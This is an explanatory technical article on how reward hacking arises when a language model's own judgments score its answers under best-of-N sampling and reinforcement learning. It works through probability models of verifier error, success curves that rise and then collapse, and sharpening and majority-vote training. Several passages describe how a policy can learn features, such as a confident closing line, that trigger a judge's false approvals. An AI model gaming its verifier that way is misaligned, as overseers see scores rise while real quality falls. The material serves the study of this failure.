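# Exploitation of a model's own verifier under best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

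## How a model comes to be scored by its own judgment

A language model can grade its own answers with a verdict or a mark. A developer can use those marks to pick the best of several answers, or to train the model toward answers that score well, but the marks then come from the same model that needs correcting. Exploitation of the model's own verifier occurs when this process turns up answers that earn high marks without deserving them, so that the marks keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

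The *policy* is the model that developers train or whose answers they select. The *verifier*, or judge, scores or accepts those answers; it may be a model, a vote among answers, or a program that runs tests. Its score is the *proxy reward*, a stand-in for *true quality*, which is what the developer wants. In arithmetic, true quality means getting the sum right, but there is no agreed way to measure it for advice to a grieving friend. Most experiments therefore use tasks with an answer key. Researchers keep the key from both the policy and the judge, and use it only to check whether the proxy reward and true quality still move together.

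When a proxy score stops tracking true quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls it overoptimization, while much of the later literature calls it reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, separates two outcomes that the term tends to blur together. As the proxy rises, true quality stalls in a plateau and falls in a divergence.

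### Two ways to push on one score

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The developer draws N answers to the same question, has the verifier score them all and returns the one with the highest score. When N is one, the score has no effect on which answer is returned, and its influence grows with every increase in N.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, the policy generates a group of answers to one question, the verifier scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score. An update then makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable, and the cycle repeats with new questions. The true quality of an answer affects the update only through the verifier's score. Gupta and Joshi point out that the procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including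 answers it approves by mistake.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, treat both filtering and reinforcement learning as reweighting. Each method takes the policy's current distribution over answers and multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends only on its score. A filter gives weight one to answers above some threshold and zero to those below it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model gives weight exp(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger shift toward high-scoring answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the name *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model toward answers it already rates highly. In their analysis, how well filtering can work depends on *coverage*, the probability that the starting model already gives to good answers.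 If the policy would write a proof only once in a billion attempts, that proof is unlikely to be among the samples a judge chooses from.

The usual gauge of how hard one has pushed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ seldom gives. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues compute it directly as log N − (N − 1)/N. Ten samples give 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give about 10. Once N is large, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so experimenters measure the divergence during training.

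KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-N to produce the same gain in quality, or the same amount of damage. A change to the policy that is unrelated to the score increases KL without affecting the proxy score or true quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a good deal. When they plotted true quality against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

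### Forms of self-verifier

A self-verifier is a verifier built from the policy itself. The simplest kind is a second prompt to the same model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give the model the problem, its own full solution and the final answer extracted from it, ask "Is the answer correct?", and turn the probability of a "Yes" into the reward. Song and colleagues also had models give marks from 1 to 10 with a written justification, or compare answers in pairs in a knock-out tournament. The choice of prompt matters because a model that judges usefully under one format may not do so under another.

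During training, such a judge normally runs on the policy's current weights, so every update to the policy also updates the judge. Rentschler and Roberts call this live evaluation. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang et al., 2023) had earlier used the alternative, a frozen copy of the model from before training. A frozen judge cannot grow more lenient as training goes on, but its blind spots also stay the same, and the policy has all of training to come across them.

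Majority voting scores a model's answers without a second prompt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sample a batch of answers to each maths problem (32 in most of their runs) and treat the most common final result as the correct one. Answers that match it earn a reward of one, and the rest earn zero. The method requires short final results that a program can compare, so it suits maths problems but not essays. Scoring by confidence takes even less computation, because the reward is calculated directly from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list several formulas of this type and note that all of them reward high confidence. Both voting and confidence scoring assume that an answer the model gives often, or with high confidence, is more likely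 to be right.

The most indirect form is a reward model trained on the model's own labels. The model compares many thousands of pairs of responses and picks the better one in each. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise the reward model's score. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a written list of principles guides the picks, made the approach well known. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the approach replaces the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does, and any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the objective. The reward model's mistakes in imitating the labels add further error.

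How much a judge must share with the policy to count as the policy's own is partly a matter of convention. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small summarization model on labels from a model of the same size, and human annotators preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time. They declined to call this strict self-improvement, because the labeller and the policy started from differently tuned versions of the same base model. The labeller would still fail to detect a flaw that both versions inherited from that base.

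*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of a model repeatedly trained on its own judgments. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. It then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scored answers, and the improved model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

### Why people expect it to work

Huang and colleagues argue that a model's own judgment can improve its answers because the model may be able to recognize a good answer yet usually fail to produce one. Training on its own output cannot give the model new information, as the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies. Huang and colleagues accept this and describe the gain as computational, since self-judgment would make better use of what the model already has.

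The reply depends on checking being easier than producing, which it plainly is for many problems. He et al. give the example of integration, where finding an antiderivative can be hard but testing a proposed one takes only numerical evaluation at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof checker Lean confirms in seconds. For language models in particular, Huang et al. argue that finding the single most probable answer to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows a reliably fast method, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

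Facts show a similar asymmetry for a different reason. Confirming that Paris is the capital of France requires recognition, while naming the capital requires recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four families, at two sizes each, and tracked both abilities through training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When retrained on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer when asked to state the fact, but still confirmed the outdated answer as well as the new one.

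The general argument also has a gap, because a problem can have an easy check that the model does not carry out. Lean and a numerical integrator do not depend on the policy's weights, so they remain just as strict when the policy improves. A model asked to judge its own answer may rely on the same misconception that produced the error. Other models do not reliably catch such mistakes either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that improving a model's generation does not naturally improve its self-verification, even on the same task.

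### One phrase for two quantities

Researchers call the hoped-for advantage the *generation-verification gap*, but they use the term for different quantities.

Song and colleagues define the gap as the improvement that verification brings. It is the average true quality of a set of answers after the judge's verdicts have reweighted them, minus the average before. A positive gap means that the verdicts carry usable information about quality, a gap of zero means that they bring no benefit, and a negative gap means that they do harm.

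*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the probability that at least one of K answers is correct minus the probability that the verifier's chosen answer is correct. This difference is the share of questions for which the policy generated a correct answer but the verifier chose an incorrect one. In Iyengar's decomposition of success, a system succeeds when a correct answer exists *and* the verifier selects it, so the gap measures failures at the second step.

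With the answers held fixed, a better judge makes the first number larger and the second smaller. A paper that finds a large gap and a paper that closes one may therefore be reporting the same good news. The sense used by Song and colleagues is the one that bears on whether self-judgment pays, and the other quantity is more clearly a selection shortfall. (A looser third usage, in Shafayat and colleagues among others, applies the phrase to any kind of task in which solutions are hard to find and easy to check.)

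### What the judge gets wrong

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to one question, 30 of them correct, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2.

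| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The judge accepts 41 answers, of which 27 (66%) are right. Picking at random from the whole pool would succeed 30% of the time, so the gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is 36 percentage points. The pool certainly contains a correct answer, so the selection shortfall is 34 points. The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, here 41 − 30, or 11 points. The judge's approval rate would therefore overstate the policy's accuracy by 11 points even before any optimization.

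The reweighting rule for reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by the same factor relative to rejected answers. The factor grows as the developer optimizes harder. At a factor of ten, approval rises from 41% to 87% and correctness from 30% to 58%. As the factor grows without limit, approval approaches 100% and correctness approaches 66%. The judge–truth gap has tripled by then, but correctness has risen throughout. If the two error rates were constant, optimizing against the model's own judgment would bring disappointing gains but would never make its answers worse.

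The judge's error rates are not constant. A false-positive rate of 0.2 is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes. The 14 wrong answers that the judge accepted may have nothing in common, or they may share a feature, such as a confident closing line, that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi call an error of the second kind exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Once training does so, the false-positive rate on new answers rises toward one, and correctness can fall below its initial 30% while the judge approves nearly every answer. Both cases start from the same table, and the proxy reward rises in both. When does optimizing against such a judge improve the answers, rather than only raise its approval rate?

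## Probability theory of choosing the best of N answers with a fallible verifier

Best-of-N sampling changes neither the policy nor the judge's error rates on the policy's answers, so any change in success as N grows comes from selection alone. Depending on the judge, success can rise to a ceiling and stay there, or rise over the first few samples and then collapse.

### Judges that accept or reject

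Suppose the developer draws N answers, has the judge accept or reject each one, and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the judge accepts none, the developer returns nothing and the attempt counts as a failure. Iyengar derives an exact formula for this procedure. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly, a the probability that an answer is correct and the judge accepts it, and s the probability that the judge accepts it, right or wrong:

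a = (true-positive rate) × p

s = a + (false-positive rate) × (1 − p)

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the judge accepts at least one of the N answers, and it can only grow with N. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and N does not affect it. Success therefore climbs toward a/s and never falls. For the judge tabulated earlier, with p = 0.3 and rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41:

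| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Chance that some answer is correct | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With a single sample, the judge makes results slightly worse, because it rejects one in ten correct answers and the developer has no other answer to return. Eight samples almost always include a correct answer, and further sampling gains almost nothing.

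The ceiling depends on the question as well as on the judge. If the policy answers correctly only 1% of the time and the judge keeps the same error rates, a/s drops to 0.04. A thousand samples would almost certainly include a correct answer, but the developer would still return a wrong one 96% of the time. A very strict judge allows more samples before false acceptances do much harm. Iyengar shows that, compared with a judge that never accepts a wrong answer, false acceptances reduce accuracy by at most N times the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a hundred samples, the reduction is at most ten percentage points.

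The curve levels off because an accept/reject judge can move the policy only a limited distance from its starting point. At large N the developer is returning a random accepted answer, and the KL divergence from the starting policy stops at log(1/s), or 0.89 nats in the example. A judge that gives every answer a different score reaches that divergence with five or six samples and exceeds it with more. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) similarly notes that many ties at any proxy's top score keep best-of-N close to the starting policy.

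Iyengar assumes that, for a given question, each answer and its verdict are independent of the other answers and verdicts. A self-verifier meets this condition if the developer samples the answers separately and has the model judge each one alone. The condition fails if the model compares answers with each other, and it fails for majority voting, where an answer's score depends on the rest of the batch. As N grows, majority voting converges on the policy's most common answer, so the probability of success on each question approaches one if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

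### Asking the same judge again

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Taking the majority verdict over several calls reduces this randomness but strengthens any bias the judge has toward accepting or rejecting an answer. Iyengar gives each answer its own probability q that a single call accepts it. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it.

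Repeating the judge's calls and taking a majority vote lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In Iyengar's example, the policy is right 40% of the time. Each call accepts a given wrong answer with probability 0.75 for 60% of wrong answers and 0.05 for the rest. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, repetition doesn't change how many correct answers it accepts, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each call instead accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, the vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in the false-positive rate.

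Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar compared one call with the majority vote of nine, with each call sent to a randomly chosen judge from a pool of eight language models. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, using nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. On MATH-500, it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%. The ceiling fell on 61% of those questions, although its average barely changed. A self-verifier's calls all go to the same model, so they probably share more mistakes than calls to eight different judges do.

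### Judges that rank

Many systems return the answer with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Consider a judge that sorts answers into three score bands, with the following shares of everything the policy writes:

| | Low score | High score | Top score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Share of the band that is correct | 5% | 73% | 0% | |

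One answer in a hundred is wrong in a way that earns the top score. The developer draws N answers and picks at random among those in the highest band that occurs. By Iyengar's formula for this case, success is a sum over the bands. Each term multiplies the probability that the band is the highest among the N answers by the share of its answers that are correct:

success = 0.048 × 0.62^N + 0.73 × (0.99^N − 0.62^N) + 0 × (1 − 0.99^N)

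| N | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

With eight samples, the chance of drawing one of the misleading answers is only 8%, and the success rate more than doubles. With a hundred samples, the chance is 63%, and the developer would do slightly better without a judge. With 256 samples, the search almost always finds a top-scoring answer, and every such answer is wrong. The average score of the returned answer keeps rising as the number of samples increases.

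By ordinary measures, this judge is better than the accept/reject judge above. It has the same true-positive rate but gives high or top scores to only 16% of wrong answers, while the other judge accepts 20%. It scores a correct answer above a wrong one 86.5% of the time, counting ties as half. If the developer treated "high" and "top" alike and picked one of those answers at random, success would rise to 0.71 as N grew and stay there, so the damage comes entirely from preferring top scores to high ones.

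In general, as N grows, success under top-score selection approaches the precision of the highest-scoring answers, while success under accept/reject selection approaches the precision of all accepted answers. A finer scale can therefore help a great deal. If the top 1% in the example were correct, success would approach one. Self-verifiers that mark answers from 1 to 10 produce many ties, but those that use a confidence score give nearly every answer a different score, so the result of a large search depends on a very small set of answers.

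### How the judge's errors spread

The 1% in the example was an assumption. Several authors have asked what kinds of scoring error would put wrong answers at the top.

In the mildest case, a judge's scores and the true quality follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the expected gain in quality is then ρ times the expected highest score, in standardized units. The proof splits quality into a part proportional to the score and a remainder unrelated to it. Selecting on the score raises only the proportional part and leaves the remainder at its average of zero. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the gain of a perfect judge at every N, and the gain keeps rising with N, but ever more slowly. Because the highest of N Gaussian draws grows so slowly, this judge needs roughly 600 samples to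 match what a perfect judge achieves with ten.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, relax the Gaussian assumption. They model the score as true quality, which lies within a fixed range, plus an independent error. They then consider what an extremely high score implies about the answer.

- Large Gaussian errors are so rare that an extreme score is better explained by high quality, and best-of-N keeps approaching the best possible answers.
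- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls off more slowly, the evidence from a higher score stops growing at some point, and success reaches a plateau.
- When errors are heavy-tailed, as with Student's t distribution, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. It then implies nothing about quality, and success falls back to the level of picking at random.

Independent errors cannot reduce success below that level. The drop to 0.06 in the worked example requires errors that depend on whether the answer is right, a case Gui and colleagues also cover. If errors are Gaussian but vary more for bad answers than for good ones, the highest-scoring answer in a large enough search is a bad one, because the wider distribution produces the most extreme scores. A self-verifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. It may give very high scores to wrong answers that rest on a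 misconception it shares and very low scores to those produced by a slip, so the scores of its wrong answers would vary widely.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, success improves on one sample if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If both are Gaussian, correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, then success rises and later falls toward zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

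N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With means one unit apart, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the peak, but it shows why two judges with the same average ability to separate right from wrong answers can fail at very different values of N. It also shows how a judge can fail at an N larger than any the developer has tried.

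### Guarantees from average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do not assume a particular shape for the judge's errors. They summarize the judge by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true quality over answers from the starting policy. They summarize the starting policy by a coverage coefficient C, which measures how much more likely a better comparison policy is to produce its answers than the starting policy is. If the comparison policy is the starting policy restricted to its correct answers, C is 1/p, where p is the starting policy's probability of answering correctly, so a large C means poor coverage.

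Their bound concerns the loss, meaning how far the returned answer falls short of the comparison policy on average. Up to constant factors, and once N is larger than about C log(R/ε), where R is the maximum reward,

loss ≤ R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term shrinks with N because more samples make the batch more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term grows because selecting from N draws can make an answer up to N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to N. In the worst case, all the added probability goes to answers the judge overrates.

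The upper bound can rise with N even when the loss does not, as with the accept/reject judge above, which satisfies the same inequality but whose success never falls. Huang and colleagues therefore add lower bounds by constructing problems on which best-of-N does lose about √(N × ε²). They also show that best-of-N cannot guarantee a loss below about ε^(2/3), even with the ideal N. The corresponding limit for all methods is about √(C × ε²). For a typical scoring error of 0.001 and good coverage, the two limits are about 0.01 and 0.001.

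These are worst cases over all judges with a given average error. Suppose a question has only right and wrong answers, and the comparison policy is the starting policy restricted to the right ones. Then no answer is more than 1/p times as probable under the comparison policy as under the starting policy. Huang and colleagues find that under such uniform coverage, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly as good as any method could be, though the developer still has to find that N.

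### Separating the budget from the pressure

In best-of-N, N sets both how many answers the developer draws and how far selection can depart from the starting policy. Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism controls these separately by adding a parameter β. The developer first draws N answers and gives each a weight of (score − λ)/β, replacing negative weights with zero, where λ is the cut-off that makes the weights average one. The developer then draws new answers one at a time, keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one kept. Because weights grow only linearly with the score, no answer can become more than about R/β times as probable as it was under the starting policy, whatever N is.

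With this method, success collapses when β is too small rather than when N is too large. The three-band judge is an example, with scores of 0, 0.9 and 1 for its bands. At β = 0.2, low-scoring answers receive weight zero, high-scoring ones about 2.6 and top-scoring ones about 3.1. The misleading answers make up 3% of what the developer returns, up from 1%, and success settles at 0.71 however large the budget. At β = 0.01 they make up 12%, and success settles at 0.64. At β = 0.001 the developer returns only top-scoring answers, and success is zero.

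The guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so success can still decline as N grows, but not below the bound. With β set to √(ε²/C), the bound matches the best possible guarantee for any method, up to constants. The exponential weights exp(score/β) used in reinforcement learning have no equivalent guarantee for any choice of β.

A frozen self-verifier meets the formal conditions, which require only a fixed, bounded score. Huang and colleagues expressly allow a reward model derived from the policy itself. However, someone using the verifier cannot compute the right β, because it depends on ε and C, which are both defined in terms of true quality. Average error is also a poor indicator of errors among the highest-scoring answers. In the three-band example, the answers that make best-of-N selection fail account for only 8% of ε².

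### Finding the turning point

If success rises and then falls, a developer would like to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the hacking threshold and argue that there can be only one. They assume that no two answers tie, that true quality is bounded, and that a larger N shifts probability steadily toward higher scores, as best-of-N does. They conclude that the curve is either monotone or has a single turning point, which leaves four shapes. For right-or-wrong questions, the conditions that Yano and colleagues give for each end of the curve sort them as follows:

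| Shape of the curve | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | Random correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Answers that dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Monotonic improvement | Yes | Correct |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Yes | Wrong |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | No | Correct |
| Falls | Immediate decline | No | Wrong |

The theorem as printed is too general. Suppose a judge sorts answers into four score bands that hold, from lowest to highest, 50%, 48%, 1.98% and 0.02% of the answers. The shares of correct answers in those bands are 20%, 80%, 10% and 90%. The probability of selecting a correct answer is then 0.49 with one sample, 0.71 with five, 0.15 with 300 and 0.89 with 20,000. It changes direction twice as the number of samples grows, although true quality is bounded as the theorem requires.

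Gui and colleagues give a condition under which the result holds. They show that the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than a plot of the average true quality of the policy's answers against their rank by score, so if the plot has one peak, the curve has at most one. The proof assumes that answers are drawn independently but makes no assumption about the form of the verifier's errors. A self-verifier that scores answers one at a time satisfies these requirements, but its plot may have more than one turning point. Among 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, Gui and colleagues found only six in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer.

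Khalaf and colleagues propose the HedgeTune algorithm to locate the peak. The developer collects a sample of answers with both the judge's scores and their true quality, converts the scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and solves for the N at which the estimated slope of the true-quality curve is zero. The same calculation can tune a softer rule, in which the developer draws a fixed number of answers and picks one at random with odds that favour higher scores. If the curve turns more than once, a zero slope may mark a minor peak or a trough. HedgeTune also requires a measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a stronger reward model could supply this, but a substitute that misses the same errors as the self-verifier would place the peak at too large an N or fail to find it.

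Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the judge's scores, treat the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and compute N* from the fit. This assumes that higher scores indicate correct answers, which is the point in question when a model verifies its own work. If the model and its judge share a misconception, the high-scoring cluster may consist of wrong answers, and the rule will count them as right.

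A rare verifier flaw is hard to rule out even with an answer key. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the success rate by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. In the three-band example, this bound is 8 percentage points at N = 8 and 63 at N = 100, so a developer who tests only at small N gets almost no warning of the flaw's effect at large N. A sample of 50 labelled answers has a 60% chance of containing no answers from that top fraction.

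Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers an auditor must generate to certify every point of a best-of-N curve up to N = K within a margin of ±ε (here the margin, not the judge's error). The number is proportional to K/ε, however well behaved the curve is. With fewer answers, the auditor cannot exclude a rare one that outscores everything seen so far and differs in correctness from the current top scorer. For 64 samples and a margin of three percentage points, K/ε is about 2,000. Other sources of uncertainty raise the number required, and certifying a curve for 100 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro took 79,133 answers. Few of these need correctness labels, since only an answer that outscores every earlier answer to the same question needs one. The labels must still come from an answer key, because a judge cannot be used to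 certify its own highest scores.

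## Theory of when training on one's own verdicts helps

Best-of-N sampling repeats its search for every new question. A developer can instead train the policy on the answers the judge picks, so that the policy writes such answers on the first attempt. The policy then also learns the judge's mistakes.

### How a model can gain without new information

A model can become more accurate by training on its own output if its weights hold information that ordinary generation fails to use. This training cannot give the model new information about the world, but accuracy also depends on how well the model uses the information it has. For example, someone who gave the wrong answer to every true-or-false question would score zero despite having all the information in the answer key.

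In their 2024 paper on sharpening, Huang and colleagues look for this information in the probabilities that a model gives to complete answers. Their self-reward is

r(y) = log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the starting policy, x the question and y a complete answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the most probable first token need not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a policy starts with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A it chooses equally among four endings, so each of those answers has probability 0.15. After B it chooses one particular ending nine times in ten, which gives that answer probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with A and never finds the most probable answer. Sampling finds it 36% of the time, and the most probable of ten samples is that answer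 99% of the time.

Fine-tuning on the selected answers stores the result of this search in the weights. Once a policy gives one complete answer more than half of its probability, greedy decoding will find it, because each token of that answer must have a probability above one half given the tokens before it. The developer therefore runs the search during training and does not need it afterwards. This works for a search that consists of many separate attempts, but Huang and colleagues cite evidence that training cannot compress long step-by-step reasoning in the same way. Their proofs also assume that the model can represent the distribution of selected answers.

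The most probable answer can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues treat the link between self-reward and quality as an empirical regularity, which they call the sharpening mechanism, and it has exceptions. In some of their tests, selecting by probability favoured short answers that skipped the working, and accuracy fell as N grew. The unused information is also finite, so with a fixed self-reward, improvement ends when the policy always writes the highest-scoring answer.

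### What coverage costs

For sharpening, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient C as the average over questions of 1/π₀(y\*), where y\* is the starting policy's most probable answer. In the example C is 2.8. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs at least about

C × log|Π| / ε²

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, and ε is the share of questions on which the trained model may still give y\* half of its probability or less. Long answers can make C enormous. A model that is 90% sure of each of 200 tokens gives the whole sequence a probability below one in a billion. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their results to answers that are nearly as probable as y\*, which are easier to find.

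Their supervised version of sharpening draws N answers to each of n questions, keeps the most probable answer to each and fine-tunes on those. The share of questions on which it fails is at most about log|Π|/n + C/N, so it needs enough questions to learn from and enough answers per question to find y\*. When n and N are well chosen, the total number of answers drawn matches the lower bound. A variant that decides question by question how many answers to draw needs fewer in total, and that total grows as 1/ε.

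The reinforcement version maximizes the self-reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Its exact solution raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to one. In the example, β = 1 squares the probabilities before rescaling and raises the top answer's probability from 0.36 to 0.59, while β = 0.25 raises it to 0.95. This version can learn from as few as two answers per question, but it separates near-ties poorly. If the two leading answers had probabilities of 0.36 and 0.35, even β = 0.1 would leave them at odds of only 1.4 to 1. The supervised version keeps the more probable answer whenever both appear in the same batch.

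Reinforcement learning has an advantage when it can explore by deliberately trying answers the policy seldom writes. Huang and colleagues prove this for models that score each answer by a weighted sum of d known features. What these models learn from one answer carries over to others with the same features, so the number of samples needed depends on d instead of C. For some of these models, the supervised version needs exponentially more samples.

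### From one round to many

Sharpening theory describes where training ends. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the path it takes. They track the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers, U_s, and of the answers it selects from its own samples, U_v. Lower values mean greater certainty. The difference G = U_s − U_v is the solver–verifier gap, and it drives both quantities down:

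dU_s/dt = −a(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −c(kG − b)

The constants are fitted to training data, and the constant a exceeds c, so the policy improves faster than its selected answers do. The gap between them shrinks exponentially to b/k, and both curves level off. For example, suppose b = 0, the policy starts at 10 and its selections start at 8. If the selections never improve, the policy stops at 8. If they improve a quarter as fast as the policy, both stop at 7.3.

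Exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainty of the small model Phi-4-mini over ten epochs, and its accuracy on maths problems rose from 30% to 45%. Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that they chose its equations to match observed behaviour instead of deriving them from how networks learn. The equations implausibly imply that worse initial answers lead to a better final model. With the other constants held fixed, a policy that starts at 11 instead of 10 ends at 7.0. The equations also track certainty rather than correctness, and they contain no term that could turn improvement into decline.

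The same reservation applies to *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more rigorous account of repeated training. They recompute the log-probability reward from the current policy after every round. With exact updates at β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, so the top answer in the example goes from 0.36 to 0.59, 0.89 and 0.996. For a single round based on n samples, they prove that if the starting model is diffuse, there can be a failure rate that no algorithm can avoid. Over many rounds, the influence of the starting model fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/√n. They define failure as giving half or less of the probability to the model's own most probable answer, so a model that becomes certain of a false answer counts as a success.

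### Training on a majority vote

Majority voting makes the problem easy to see, because the reward takes only two values. He and colleagues apply the exp(reward/β) weights of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which are e^(1/β) for the majority answer and one for all others. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one fully optimized round therefore changes its odds by a constant factor:

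p/(1 − p) → e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

With β = 1 the factor is 2.72. Starting from a probability of 0.40:

| Fully optimized rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the majority answer | 0.67 | 1.81 | 4.93 | 13.4 |
| Probability of the majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Real training takes only partial steps toward each round's optimum, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still converges geometrically to one if every step makes some minimum progress.

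The result also depends on resetting the reference policy, so that each round's KL penalty is measured from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the starting policy, every round would have the same optimum and the probability would stop at 0.64. In practice the penalty is often too weak for this to matter. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 for TTRL, a well-known form of majority-vote training. At that value, a single fully optimized round would give the majority answer practically all the probability.

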